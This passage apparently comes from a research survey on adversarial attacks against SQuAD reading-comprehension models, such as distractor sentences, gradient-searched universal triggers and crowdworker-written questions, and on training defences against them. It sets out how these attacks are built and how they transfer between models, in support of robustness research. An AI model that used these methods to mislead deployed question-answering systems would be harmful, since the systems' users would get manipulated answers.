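AddAny lowers the models' scores by 39 points more than AddCommon does, and the methods differ only in whether the search can use the question's words. This is strong evidence that the models rely on word matching. But AddCommon still lowers their scores by almost 30 points using words from a general list, which suggests that word matching isn't their only weakness.

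AddAny's strings are gibberish. The search could produce a string that contradicts the correct answer, but Jia and Liang checked 100 strings that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble, and none did. A more serious objection is that such text doesn't appear in encyclopedias or newspapers, and SQuAD has no examples that would train a model to ignore it. A score of 6.7 shows only how badly these models do when a string is chosen to mislead them.

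AddSent's sentences are easier to defend because they are grammatical, but many are strange, such as one claiming that an Alaskan archipelago consists almost entirely of hamsters. AddSent can show that a model confuses an answer with a sentence that merely resembles one, even though few real passages end with an irrelevant sentence that closely imitates the question. If anything, the strangeness should help a reader who understands the passage, since a claim about hamsters is easy to dismiss.

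### Sixteen models and a group of people

Jia and Liang designed AddSent around two architectures, so it might have exploited weaknesses that only those two have. To check, they ran it on twelve more published models that they hadn't used while developing it. Average F1 across all sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The smallest loss was 27 points, for the logistic regression model released with SQuAD, and the largest was 46.

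The models' scores fell by different amounts, enough to change their ranking. The BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 on the original questions to 34.2 under AddSent, while the single version of another model, Mnemonic Reader, fell from 78.5 to 46.6. Dynamic Chunk Reader, more than ten points behind the BiDAF ensemble on the original questions, also overtook it under AddSent, with 37.8. So among models of that generation, a lead of a few points on SQuAD was a poor guide to which model would score better when a misleading sentence was added.

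Mnemonic Reader has a layer that compares distant parts of the passage with one another. Jia and Liang suggest that this helps it combine all the evidence for the correct answer and so assign that answer more confidence than the fake one. They didn't test this explanation, for example by removing the layer. An ensemble of BiDAF models scored 4.5 points higher than a single one on the original questions, but no higher under AddSent.

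The researchers also tested groups of three crowdworkers on the altered passages, again by majority vote.

| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (F1) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Sixteen models, average (F1) | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

Most of the 13-point drop in human scores under AddSent probably comes from how the test picks its examples. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and a different group of people answers each version. Suppose each group gets a question wrong 5% of the time through carelessness alone, and the groups' mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of five groups gets it wrong is then $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, so the human score would fall even if all five groups saw the original passage.

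AddOneSent avoids this problem because it uses one sentence and one result. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the models lost an average of 29. This is the fairest comparison in the study, and it leaves little doubt that the sentences mislead the models far more than they mislead people. The models lost 39 points under AddSent, so about 10 of those points come from picking the worst sentence.

The human participants' mistakes support the same interpretation. When they answered a question correctly on the original passage but incorrectly under AddSent, their wrong answer came from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

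### Whether the sentences are valid

Jia and Liang checked whether the added sentences gave a second correct answer, which would make the models lose points unfairly. They looked at 100 random cases that the BiDAF ensemble got right before the change and wrong after it. In one, the added sentence could be read as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which is too close in meaning. Seven other added sentences had small grammatical errors that didn't make them harder to understand.

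Because the sample contained only 100 examples, the true rate of invalid examples could be several times higher than 1%. But the researchers checked only the model's failures, where invalid examples are most likely to appear, since an added sentence that really answers the question can legitimately change the model's answer. Even if 5% of the failures were invalid, they would account for only a small part of the drop in performance.

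### When the sentence succeeds

When the four main models failed under AddSent on questions they had answered exactly right with the original passage, they took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. The added sentence therefore misled the models as intended, rather than merely disrupting their reading of the rest of the passage.

Some of the remaining errors come from how these models choose a span. The single BiDAF model gave an answer of more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures, although no answer in the development set is that long. BiDAF predicts the start and end separately, so it can place the start in the original text and the end in an added sentence. Match-LSTM works in a similar way, but it has a fixed rule against very long answers.

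Jia and Liang also counted the changes between the question and the added sentence in the same 100 BiDAF failures that they checked for validity. A name was different in 75 cases, a number or date in 17, and a word had been replaced by its antonym in 33. Some sentences had more than one change. Crowdworkers had introduced other changes in seven cases. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", one wrote "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". This is hardly the right type of answer, so word overlap alone seems to have misled the model in that case.

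The models were more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, and in a short question that may be the only word that identifies the topic. If "Who founded Yale?" became a sentence about who founded Harvard, the sentence would share only "founded" with the question. A sentence made from a long question still shares many words with it, so it looks relevant.

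The models also did better when the question shared an exact phrase with the original passage. Of the BiDAF ensemble's successes, 41.5% had a question that shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Neither pattern suggests that the model understood the passages on which it succeeded, because a program that only counted matching words would also do best when the true sentence repeats a phrase from the question or the false one has lost its key word. BiDAF's remaining 34 F1 under AddSent may therefore include many answers that it reached by matching words.

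### Examples made for one model and tried on another

An added sentence could mislead a model because of a tendency that all SQuAD models learn, or because of a chance result of that model's training. To distinguish between the two, Jia and Liang took the examples they had chosen to make each of the four main models fail and tested the other three on them.

AddSent's examples transferred well between models. The single BiDAF model scored 45.7 F1 with random approved sentences, 40.3 with the sentences that were worst for the single Match-LSTM model, and 34.3 with the sentences that were worst for BiDAF itself. A sentence that fools one model is thus more likely than a random one to fool another, which suggests that the models share weaknesses.

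AddAny's examples transferred much less between models. The single BiDAF model scored 4.8 on the word sequences found by searching against it, but the single Match-LSTM model scored 58.4 on the same sequences, 13 points below its ordinary score. Even the BiDAF ensemble scored 46.4 on them. Most of AddAny's effect therefore depends on access to the particular model under attack. However, sequences made for the BiDAF ensemble reduced the single BiDAF model's score to 25.0.

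AddAny finds a new sequence for every passage. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for phrases that would each work on any passage. They chose a false answer for each of four kinds of question ("who", "when", "where" and "why") and searched for surrounding words that would make BiDAF return that answer most often. The search used the model's gradients to estimate how changing each word would affect the output. They built the phrases using 2,000 questions held out from the training data, then added them to the development passages.

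BiDAF returned exactly the chosen answer to 48% of "who" questions, 47% of "where", 44% of "when" and 32% of "why". This is a stricter standard than AddSent's, which counts any wrong answer against the model. Adding the chosen answer without the surrounding words was much less effective. On three models not used in the search, the same phrases succeeded between 4% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and question type. An attacker could therefore build a phrase with one model and use it on another, though not reliably.

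Wallace and colleagues then investigated why the phrases work. When they cut each question down to its question word, BiDAF returned the chosen answer to every "who", "when" and "where" question and to 96% of "why" questions. With the full question, the "who" phrase worked only about half the time, so the other words in the question do make the model less likely to return the false answer. In several cases, replacing the false answer with another of the same type did not make the phrase less effective, which again suggests that the model matches answers to questions by type.

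The words near the answer also matter. But when Wallace and colleagues built other phrases from the words that most often appear next to real answers of each type, the best did only slightly better than the answer alone. Shuffling the words in the successful phrases lowered their average success rate, so the models had learned something about word order too, which a count of neighbouring words doesn't capture.

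The phrases were designed for the beginning of the passage, but many also worked at the end. The success rate of the phrase for "why" questions rose from 32% at the beginning to 37% at the end. Like the result from the AddSent variant, this is evidence that the position of the misleading text is not the only reason the models fail.

### Scores of later models

Jia and Liang tested only models that came before BERT. Most AddSent scores for later models come from papers that proposed a new training method and compared it with ordinary training. *QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) gives scores for QANet and for BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two main versions. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) gives scores for BERT-large, and *InfoBERT* (2020) has results for RoBERTa-large.

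Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same test in *Look Within or Look Beyond?* to compare full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters (its internal numbers), with methods that adjust only a few. The figures below are for full fine-tuning. OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, which may explain its lower SQuAD score.

| Model | Source | SQuAD F1 | AddOneSent F1 | AddSent F1 | Loss under AddSent |
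|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | Jia and Liang | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.2 |
| QANet | Yeh and Chen | 83.8 | 55.7 | 45.2 | 38.6 |
| BERT-base | Yeh and Chen | 88.5 | 63.4 | 51.0 | 37.5 |
| BERT-large | Yang and colleagues | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 30.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | *InfoBERT* | 93.5 | 80.6 | 72.9 | 20.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | Liu and colleagues | 89.9 | – | 71.1 | 18.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | Liu and colleagues | 92.4 | – | 77.7 | 14.7 |
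| OPT-13B | Liu and colleagues | 78.6 | – | 63.7 | 14.9 |

Better pretrained models lose much less than BiDAF did, even though none of them were trained on misleading sentences. The RoBERTa-large model in *InfoBERT* scored 5 points higher than BERT-base on SQuAD but 22 points higher on AddSent. It still lost 12.9 points under AddOneSent, nearly four times as much as the people in the original study, although it scored slightly higher than they did on unaltered questions.

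Small differences between rows from different papers mean little. The two RoBERTa-large models differ by almost 5 points under AddSent, perhaps because of their training or because the researchers counted the variants of each question differently. The choice of questions can matter even more. AddSent's usual average includes questions whose passages are unchanged because no approved sentence was available. *InfoBERT* and the other papers in the table report scores for the whole test, whereas *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) includes only altered examples whose questions contain a question word such as "who" or "what". On those, a BERT model fell from 87.8 to 39.2 F1, about 12 points lower than BERT-base scored in Yeh and Chen's experiment.

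A model designed differently can also do well on AddSent without doing especially well on SQuAD. In results listed by Yang and colleagues, the model KAR scored 83.5 on SQuAD, 8 points below BERT-large, but came within a point of it on AddSent and beat it by a point on AddOneSent. KAR uses information from WordNet, the database from which AddSent takes its antonyms, so it may have had an advantage on this test that it wouldn't have on misleading sentences from another source.

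Liu and colleagues also report that RoBERTa-large lost less than 2 points on AddAny. They used existing adversarial test sets, however, and word sequences found by a search against one model do much less harm to others. The result therefore doesn't show that RoBERTa-large would do as well on AddAny as Jia and Liang ran it. A new search against RoBERTa-large might well find more damaging sequences.

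In the most recent study, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (January 2026), Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tested two sizes of ELECTRA, a pretrained model that learns by detecting which words in a text have been replaced. With ordinary SQuAD training, ELECTRA-base fell from 85.5 to 68.9 exact match under AddSent, and the much smaller ELECTRA-small fell from 78.2 to 54.0. They seem to have scored each variant separately instead of counting only the worst result for each question, because one of their breakdowns covers 3,560 items and the test has only 1,000 questions. That would make their version easier than the original. The score for ELECTRA-small is also uncertain, because the correct answers in that breakdown add up to 41%, not 54%. ELECTRA-base's loss of 16.6 points is more in line with other work, such as the 18.6 points of exact match that Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa-base lost.

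## Training models to resist misleading sentences

The obvious remedy for misleading sentences is to include some in the training data, so that a model is penalized whenever it answers from one. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the unedited sentences that AddSent's rules produce. They trained one model from scratch on the ordinary SQuAD examples plus the altered ones, and another on the ordinary examples alone.

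| Test (F1) | Ordinary training | Training with AddSent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod puts the misleading sentence at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The retrained model gained 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod.

In every altered training example, the misleading sentence came last and contained an answer from AddSent's short list of fake answers. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the answers on the list. It probably combined the two clues, because a model that ignored every last sentence would miss many ordinary questions, but the retrained model's SQuAD score hardly fell. With these clues, it could avoid the added sentence without checking whether that sentence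 answered the question.

### Varying the position and the fake answer

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so the result doesn't show which clue mattered more. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) tests the two changes separately, using a version of BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo. It also introduces AddSentDiverse, a program to generate training sentences without either clue.

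AddSentDiverse alters the question as AddSent does but inserts the resulting misleading sentence at a random place in the passage. The distribution of correct answers' positions is then almost the same in the altered passages as in the originals. AddSentDiverse also draws each fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type, so a model can't recognize the misleading sentence by a particular name.

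In both kinds of adversarial training, altered examples made up 20% of the data. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent (sentence at end) | Sentence at beginning | Sentence at random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

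Moving the misleading sentence to the beginning of the passage lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore relied mostly on the sentence's position. When the sentence was at a random place, 77% of the model's errors were answers taken from it, so the model was still easily misled without position as a clue.

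Wang and Bansal then varied one feature of AddSentDiverse at a time. A model trained with the misleading sentence always at the beginning scored 79.8 when the test also put it there, but 60.2 when the test put it at the end. Training with the sentence in the middle gave about 74 on both tests, although neither puts it there. Training with random placement gave 77.4 when the test sentence was at the beginning and 76.3 when it was at the end. The variety of fake answers mattered less. A model trained with random placement but AddSent's fixed list of fake answers lost 3.7 points when the test used other fake answers, compared with 0.4 for a model trained with varied ones.

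The researchers also marked, in the model's input, every passage word that has a synonym or antonym in the question, and every question word that has one in the passage. Word vectors often place antonyms close together, because words such as "domestic" and "foreign" occur in similar contexts, so a sentence with a swapped antonym is hard for a model to recognise. After training with AddSentDiverse, the marks raised the AddSent score from 77.0 to 78.9 and brought the SQuAD score back up to 84.5. With ordinary training, they added only 2 points to an AddSent score of 42.5, probably because a model rarely needs them to answer ordinary SQuAD questions.

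The marks and AddSent's antonyms both come from WordNet, so the marks might help less against sentences that people write. A third of the final model's errors on AddSent were answers taken from the added sentence, and nearly two thirds were on questions that the model also got wrong without that sentence.

A model can score well on the adversary it trained with either by comparing each sentence with the question or by merely recognising the adversary's sentences. To tell which, researchers need to test the model on an adversary it didn't encounter in training. A model trained with AddSent scores 2.6 points higher on the AddSent test than one trained with AddSentDiverse, but between 17 and 30 points lower on the other three misleading-sentence tests.

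By this standard, AddSentDiverse is a real improvement, but the evidence is limited. Wang and Bansal's tests differ only in where the misleading sentence appears and which fake answer it contains, the two features that their training data varied. All the tests use AddSent's rules to turn the question into a false statement, so a model could still have learned, for example, to avoid choosing answers from any sentence that follows the question's wording unusually closely. Tests with another kind of text, such as the phrases that Wallace and colleagues built to work on any passage, would be more informative.

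### Small changes to the word vectors

Yang and colleagues used a form of adversarial training, borrowed from image classification, that doesn't add any sentences. BERT represents each input token as a vector. During training, the researchers shifted these vectors in the direction that most increased the model's error, by amounts too small to turn one word into another, and trained the model to give the same correct answer anyway.

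Let $x$ be the word vectors of an example, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. The gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the shift is

$$r = \epsilon\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $\epsilon$ sets its size relative to the vectors. Yang and colleagues used 0.01 for SQuAD, a shift of 1%. The model then minimises the sum of its loss on the original and shifted inputs, $L(x,y) + L(x+r,y)$. The shift depends on the model's current state, so the program recalculates it for every batch of examples.

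Adversarial training raised BERT-large from 91.4 to 92.2 F1 on SQuAD. Adding a variant that looks for the shift in the input that most changes the model's predictions gave the best score, 92.4. This variant doesn't need correct answers, so it could also be used on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

The best version also did better with misleading sentences, rising from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent. Yang and colleagues attribute most of this to the model's better general performance. The relative gains support this explanation, since the training recovered about 12% of the points BERT had been missing on SQuAD, but only 6% of those on AddSent and 5% on AddOneSent.

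There was little reason to expect more, because tiny shifts leave the meaning of a passage unchanged, so training on them addresses oversensitivity, whereas AddSent tests for overstability. The training did help with rare words, whose vectors a model has few chances to learn. On SQuAD 2.0, it added 2.2 points on the examples with the most rare words, compared with 0.9 on those with the fewest.

### Training alongside a model that knows only the shortcut

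Training can also discourage a shortcut without showing the model any misleading sentences. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first built a weak model that could use only the shortcut. They combined its predictions with the main model's during training and discarded the weak model before the test. Because the weak model already gets the easy questions right, the main model has less to gain from learning the shortcut.

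For SQuAD, the weak model compares each sentence of the passage with the question, giving more weight to rare words, and assigns the same score to every word in a sentence. It can point to the most similar sentence but not to an answer within it. If $p_i$ is the main model's probability that the answer starts at word $i$, and $b_i$ is the weak model's, the combined probability is

$$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i) = \frac{p_i b_i}{\sum_j p_j b_j}$$

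This combination is called a product of experts. The program does the same for the end of the answer. Training adjusts only the main model to raise $\hat{p}$ for the correct answer. The main model then answers the test questions with $p$ alone.

To use invented figures, suppose there are two possible answers and the main model is undecided, giving each a probability of 0.5.

| Question | Weak model's probability for the correct answer | Main model's | Combined |
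|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching works | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Word matching fails | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the combined probability of the correct answer is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The correction to the main model's score for the correct answer equals the probability that the combination still gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.2 when word matching works and 0.8 when it fails, so the correction is four times as large when it fails. Without the weak model, both corrections would be 0.5.

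A plain product trusts the weak model equally on every question. Clark and colleagues also tried a version in which the main model learns a weight $g(x)$ for each example $x$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + g(x)\log b_i)$$

On SQuAD, training pushed the weak model's weight towards zero, so the weak model had almost no effect and the AddSent score didn't improve. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the loss that encourages a confident contribution from the weak model. With one version of the weak model, this raised the average weight from 0.13 to 5.16.

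They tested the methods on an updated BiDAF. In the rows marked "filtered", the weak model ignores numbers and pronouns when it compares sentences.

| Training | SQuAD F1 | AddOneSent F1 | AddSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 53.9 | 42.5 |
| Plain product | 78.2 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| Plain product, filtered | 78.6 | 57.7 | 47.2 |
| Learned weight with penalty | 74.1 | 58.3 | 48.3 |
| Learned weight with penalty, filtered | 75.9 | 60.7 | 51.8 |

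The best method raised the AddSent score by 9.3 points and lowered the SQuAD score by 4.7. None of these models had seen a misleading sentence in training, so they couldn't have learned where the sentences appear or which fake answers they contain. But Clark and colleagues used some knowledge of the test. They introduced the filter because AddSent's sentences never repeat a number or pronoun from the question, and they chose the strength of the penalty by its results on the test set, which they call an important caveat. The unfiltered plain product avoids both problems, but it gained only 1.9 points on AddSent and lost 2.4 on SQuAD.

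*Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes an automatic search for useful ways to alter SQuAD training examples. The resulting models improved on NewsQA and on questions in German, Russian and Turkish without training on any of them. However, the search chose alterations using scores on development questions from each target dataset, so the method needs labelled questions from any new source.

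Clark and colleagues point out that using a weak model makes the main model's training less efficient. Questions that the weak model answers well contribute little to training, so the effect is much like removing some of them. This may explain part of the drop in performance on SQuAD, although some drop is also expected when a model stops using a rule that works on most SQuAD questions.

### Answers in unfamiliar positions

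Researchers have used the same method against two shortcuts based on position. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee et al., 2020) trained BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage. The model scored 37.5 F1 on the development set, compared with 85.1 for a BERT model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. It scored 85.8 on questions with answers in the first sentence, but only 12.1 on the rest.

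The weak model in this experiment adds a fixed bonus to the score of every word in the first sentence, without reading the passage. Combining it with BERT in a plain product raised the development score to only 42.2, whereas a learned weight raised it to 81.6. The size of the bonus probably explains the difference. In the plain product, the bonus multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by about 2.7. Every answer in the training set is in the first sentence, and the bonus is far too small to account for that, so BERT still had to learn the pattern itself. The learned weight averaged 7.4, which multiplies those odds by more than 1,600.

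Shuffling the sentences in the training passages worked just as well, giving a score of 81.9 without using a weak model. Ko and colleagues don't recommend it, because a model can't learn to combine sentences properly from scrambled passages.

BERT trained on all of SQuAD didn't have this problem. It scored 88.7 on questions with answers in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest, and adding the weak model barely changed its overall score. The experiment shows that the method can remove a strong bias that researchers have created on purpose and can describe exactly, but not that ordinary SQuAD models need it.

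Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, studied how far an answer is from the nearest word that also occurs in the question. If the answer runs from word $s$ to word $e$, a shared word at position $j$ has the relative position

$$f(j,s,e)=\begin{cases} j-s & \text{if } j<s\\ 0 & \text{if } s\le j\le e\\ j-e & \text{if } j>e\end{cases}$$

and $d$ is the value closest to zero among all the shared words. One SQuAD question asks how often Notre Dame's magazine *The Juggler* is published. The passage says that it "is released twice a year", and the answer is "twice". The nearest shared word is "is", two words to the left, so $d = -2$.

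One BERT model was trained only on the 33,256 SQuAD questions where the nearest word shared by the question and passage comes before the answer. On development questions where the shared word comes immediately after the answer, it scored 71.6 F1, compared with 92.5 for BERT trained on all of SQuAD. It trailed by only 1.9 points where the shared word comes immediately before the answer, so the smaller training set explains little of the 20.9-point gap.

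For the weak model, Shinoda and colleagues trained a second BERT whose only input is whether each word of the passage occurs in the question. It can learn whatever pattern of positions the training set contains, so, unlike Ko and colleagues, they didn't have to describe the bias in advance. With a learned weight, this method raised the score from 71.6 to 82.7 on examples where the shared words come immediately after the answer, and lowered it by 2.1 points where they come immediately before.

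The benefit largely disappeared when the researchers trained on all of SQuAD. Ordinary BERT scored above 90 when the nearest shared word was one or two words from the answer, but about 82 when it was three or more away, and the weak model didn't reduce this gap. The one large gain, from 67.1 to 80.4, was on questions that share no words with the passage. The development set has only 15 of these, and the researchers call the result unreliable.

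### High scores on AddSent in 2026

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report the highest scores after adversarial training. They trained ELECTRA on 80% ordinary and 20% AddSent examples, and the exact match score of ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) rose from 68.9 to 88.4 on AddSent and from 85.5 to 90.0 on SQuAD.

They then added a method aimed at confusion between names. When the answer is a person, date, place or other entity, a program finds up to five others of the same type in the passage. If $S_c$ is the model's score for the correct answer and $S_k$ its score for the $k$-th alternative, an extra loss rewards the model for ranking the correct one higher:

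$$L_{contrast} = -\log\frac{\exp(S_c)}{\exp(S_c)+\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

ELECTRA-base reached 89.9 on AddSent and 90.7 on SQuAD when this loss and the ordinary one had equal weight. A similar effort aimed at negation added only 0.5 points on AddSent, although the researchers had linked 40.4% of ELECTRA-small's errors to negation. AddSent's rules replace words and don't insert "not", so for many of those errors, the passage may have contained a negative unrelated to the mistake.

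ELECTRA-small, with 14 million parameters, gained 12.6 points on AddSent from the 80–20 mixture but lost 15.3 points on SQuAD. When AddSent examples made up 30% or more of the data, it scored lower on both tests than it did with ordinary training. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that a small model lacks the capacity to learn both tasks and that a larger one can avoid the trade-off.

However, the training and test sentences both come from AddSent, which uses the same rules, sentence position and list of fake answers for both. The 89.9 score should therefore be compared with the 70.4 F1 that Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF reached on AddSent, not with its 39.2 on AddSentMod. The researchers leave tests on other adversarial datasets to future work.

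The training and test examples may also overlap. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh don't describe how they separated them. They trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half of the 3,560 in one of their breakdowns of test results. They also report 10,570 SQuAD examples in the mixture, exactly the size of the development set they used for testing. Overlap would help explain why ELECTRA-base improved by 4.5 points on SQuAD, when the same kind of training slightly lowered the SQuAD scores of Jia and Liang's and Wang and Bansal's models. But if ELECTRA-small had trained on the test questions, its large loss on SQuAD would be hard to explain, so these figures don't establish whether the examples overlap.

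Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also varied the training data by adding 715 examples with other misleading sentences, including paraphrases, swapped names, negations and false numbers. ELECTRA-base's AddSent score fell from 88.4 to 86.1, and they advise practitioners to prioritize a larger model over more diverse data. Wang and Bansal's varied sentences lowered the AddSent score by about as much but made the model far better on the tests that AddSent training had not prepared it for. ELECTRA-base may have improved in the same way, but its AddSent score doesn't measure this.

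## Questions reworded or written to defeat a model

Jia and Liang changed only the passage, while other researchers changed the question. Some tested for oversensitivity by rewording it without changing its meaning, and others tested for overstability by changing its meaning.

Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, illustrate both errors with one passage. In it, New York has been the largest city in America since the 1790s, and Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. The original question is which city in America was the largest in the 1790s. An overstable model still answers "New York" when the question is about Canada. An oversensitive model switches to "Philadelphia" when the question refers to "the nineties of the 18th century". Zhou and colleagues trace both errors partly to word vectors, which are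 similar for "America" and "Canada" but very different for "1790s" and the longer phrase.

A simple fix for one error can make the other worse. A model that abstained whenever the passage lacked a word from the question would be right to abstain on the "Canada" question, but it would also abstain on the paraphrase, which it should answer.

### Edits that keep the meaning

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, looked for rewordings that keep the meaning of an input but change a model's prediction. They generalised these rewordings into simple replacement rules that cause errors on many inputs. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, give the example of replacing "Who is" with "Who's". Ribeiro and colleagues used the rules to find faults in leading models, including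 models for reading comprehension, without access to their internal workings.

A trivial replacement rule that changes many answers is more informative than a single failure, because it probably reveals a specific fault that the model's developers can correct. A single failure may occur only because the model gave two spans almost the same probability, in which case nearly any edit could change its answer.

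Changing names also shouldn't matter to a reader who relies on the passage. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) reports that models trained on SQuAD, Natural Questions or HotpotQA lost at most 6% of their performance under one such change, while models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA lost about 20%. The paper suggests this is because passages in human-annotated datasets usually contain enough evidence for the answer, so a model can learn to use it. In datasets where the evidence is often missing, a model may rely on what it knows about particular people and places.

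This is a good result for SQuAD, but SQuAD models could achieve it with the shortcuts they use. A program that only matched words would be just as accurate after a name was changed, as long as the new name appeared in both the question and the passage.

### Edits that change the meaning

Welbl and colleagues searched for the opposite error, which they call undersensitivity, where a model keeps its answer even though the question's meaning has changed. They used BERT-large trained on SQuAD 2.0, so the model had learned to abstain when a passage doesn't answer the question. One passage says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. It gave the same answer with a probability of 99% when "Fort Caroline" in the question was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer".

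To find such questions, a program replaces names with others of the same type, or ordinary words with others of the same part of speech. If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $\hat{y}$ the model's original answer, the program looks for a case in which

$$P(\hat{y}\mid x') > P(\hat{y}\mid x)$$

This condition is strict, because a model that keeps its answer with slightly less confidence does not count as failing. At each step, the program tries a random sample of replacements and keeps the five most promising questions to change further. With up to six steps and 256 candidates for each of the five questions, it can run the model as many as 7,680 times on one original question.

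A search of this size found a successful change of names for 54.7% of the questions that BERT tried to answer. A single change, chosen from 32 candidates, was enough for 34%. Replacing ordinary words succeeded for up to 95% of questions, but many of the altered questions made little sense.

Some altered questions aren't valid, because a replacement can produce nonsense or a question with the same answer. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind and judged 84% of the name changes valid, but only 51% of the word changes. If the sample is representative, a long search for the worst case found valid changes that BERT failed on for about 46% of the questions it tried to answer.

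The failures fit the type-matching shortcut. Questions beginning with "what", which gives little indication of the answer's type, made up 42.1% of the questions on which the search succeeded and 56.4% of the others. A model has to use more of the wording of such a question to choose between candidate answers. RoBERTa failed too, on 34.5% of questions, and BERT failed on nine tenths of those. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2021) tested 12 model configurations with four training sets and found that they consistently struggled when an edit changed the meaning of the text.

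The failure rate is higher on SQuAD 1.1 (70%) than on SQuAD 2.0 (34%), but a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 can't abstain, so its failures are harder to interpret.

Welbl and colleagues then added randomly altered questions to the training data, marked as unanswerable. This lowered the failure rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, or to 20.7% when the test used names that had not appeared in the altered training questions. The overall SQuAD 2.0 score stayed at 76.5 F1, but the model shifted towards abstaining. Its F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones. Training instead on alterations that the program had searched for lowered the failure rate only to 28.3%, but it reduced the score on answerable questions by less than one point.

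Training on randomly altered questions also helped on tests they weren't built for. Although BERT-large saw no misleading sentences in training, its score on AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3 F1. Welbl and colleagues also trained BERT-base on questions whose passages contained only one possible answer of the right type, then tested it on passages with several. Adding altered questions to the training raised its score on questions about numbers from 48.0 to 58.9 F1. A model trained and tested on the same mixture of both kinds of passage scored 80.5, so the altered questions closed about a third of the gap.

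### Letting people look for the failures

A program that swaps words can't produce a new kind of question, so Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write the questions for *Beat the AI*, using a method called model-in-the-loop collection. Each worker read a passage from SQuAD, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. A model trained on SQuAD answered immediately, and the worker kept trying until the model got a question wrong.

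The model won if its answer had an F1 score above 40% against the worker's, so a worker couldn't win just because the two answers ended in slightly different places.

The researchers repeated the process with BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, collecting 12,000 questions against each: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The 36,000 questions are now known as AdversarialQA. Workers beat BiDAF on 59% of their attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%, although RoBERTa had scored 93.6 F1 on SQuAD's development questions.

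Workers might also beat a model by writing a bad question. Bartolo and colleagues therefore had three other people answer each validation and test question, and kept the question only if at least one of them matched the original answer. Between 83% and 88% of the questions passed, with the lowest share in the set written against RoBERTa. The researchers did not check every training question this way, so some of those are probably unanswerable or have the wrong answer.

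The table gives F1 scores for models trained only on SQuAD. The SQuAD scores are lower than usual because the researchers kept only one reference answer for each question.

| Model | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT-large | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
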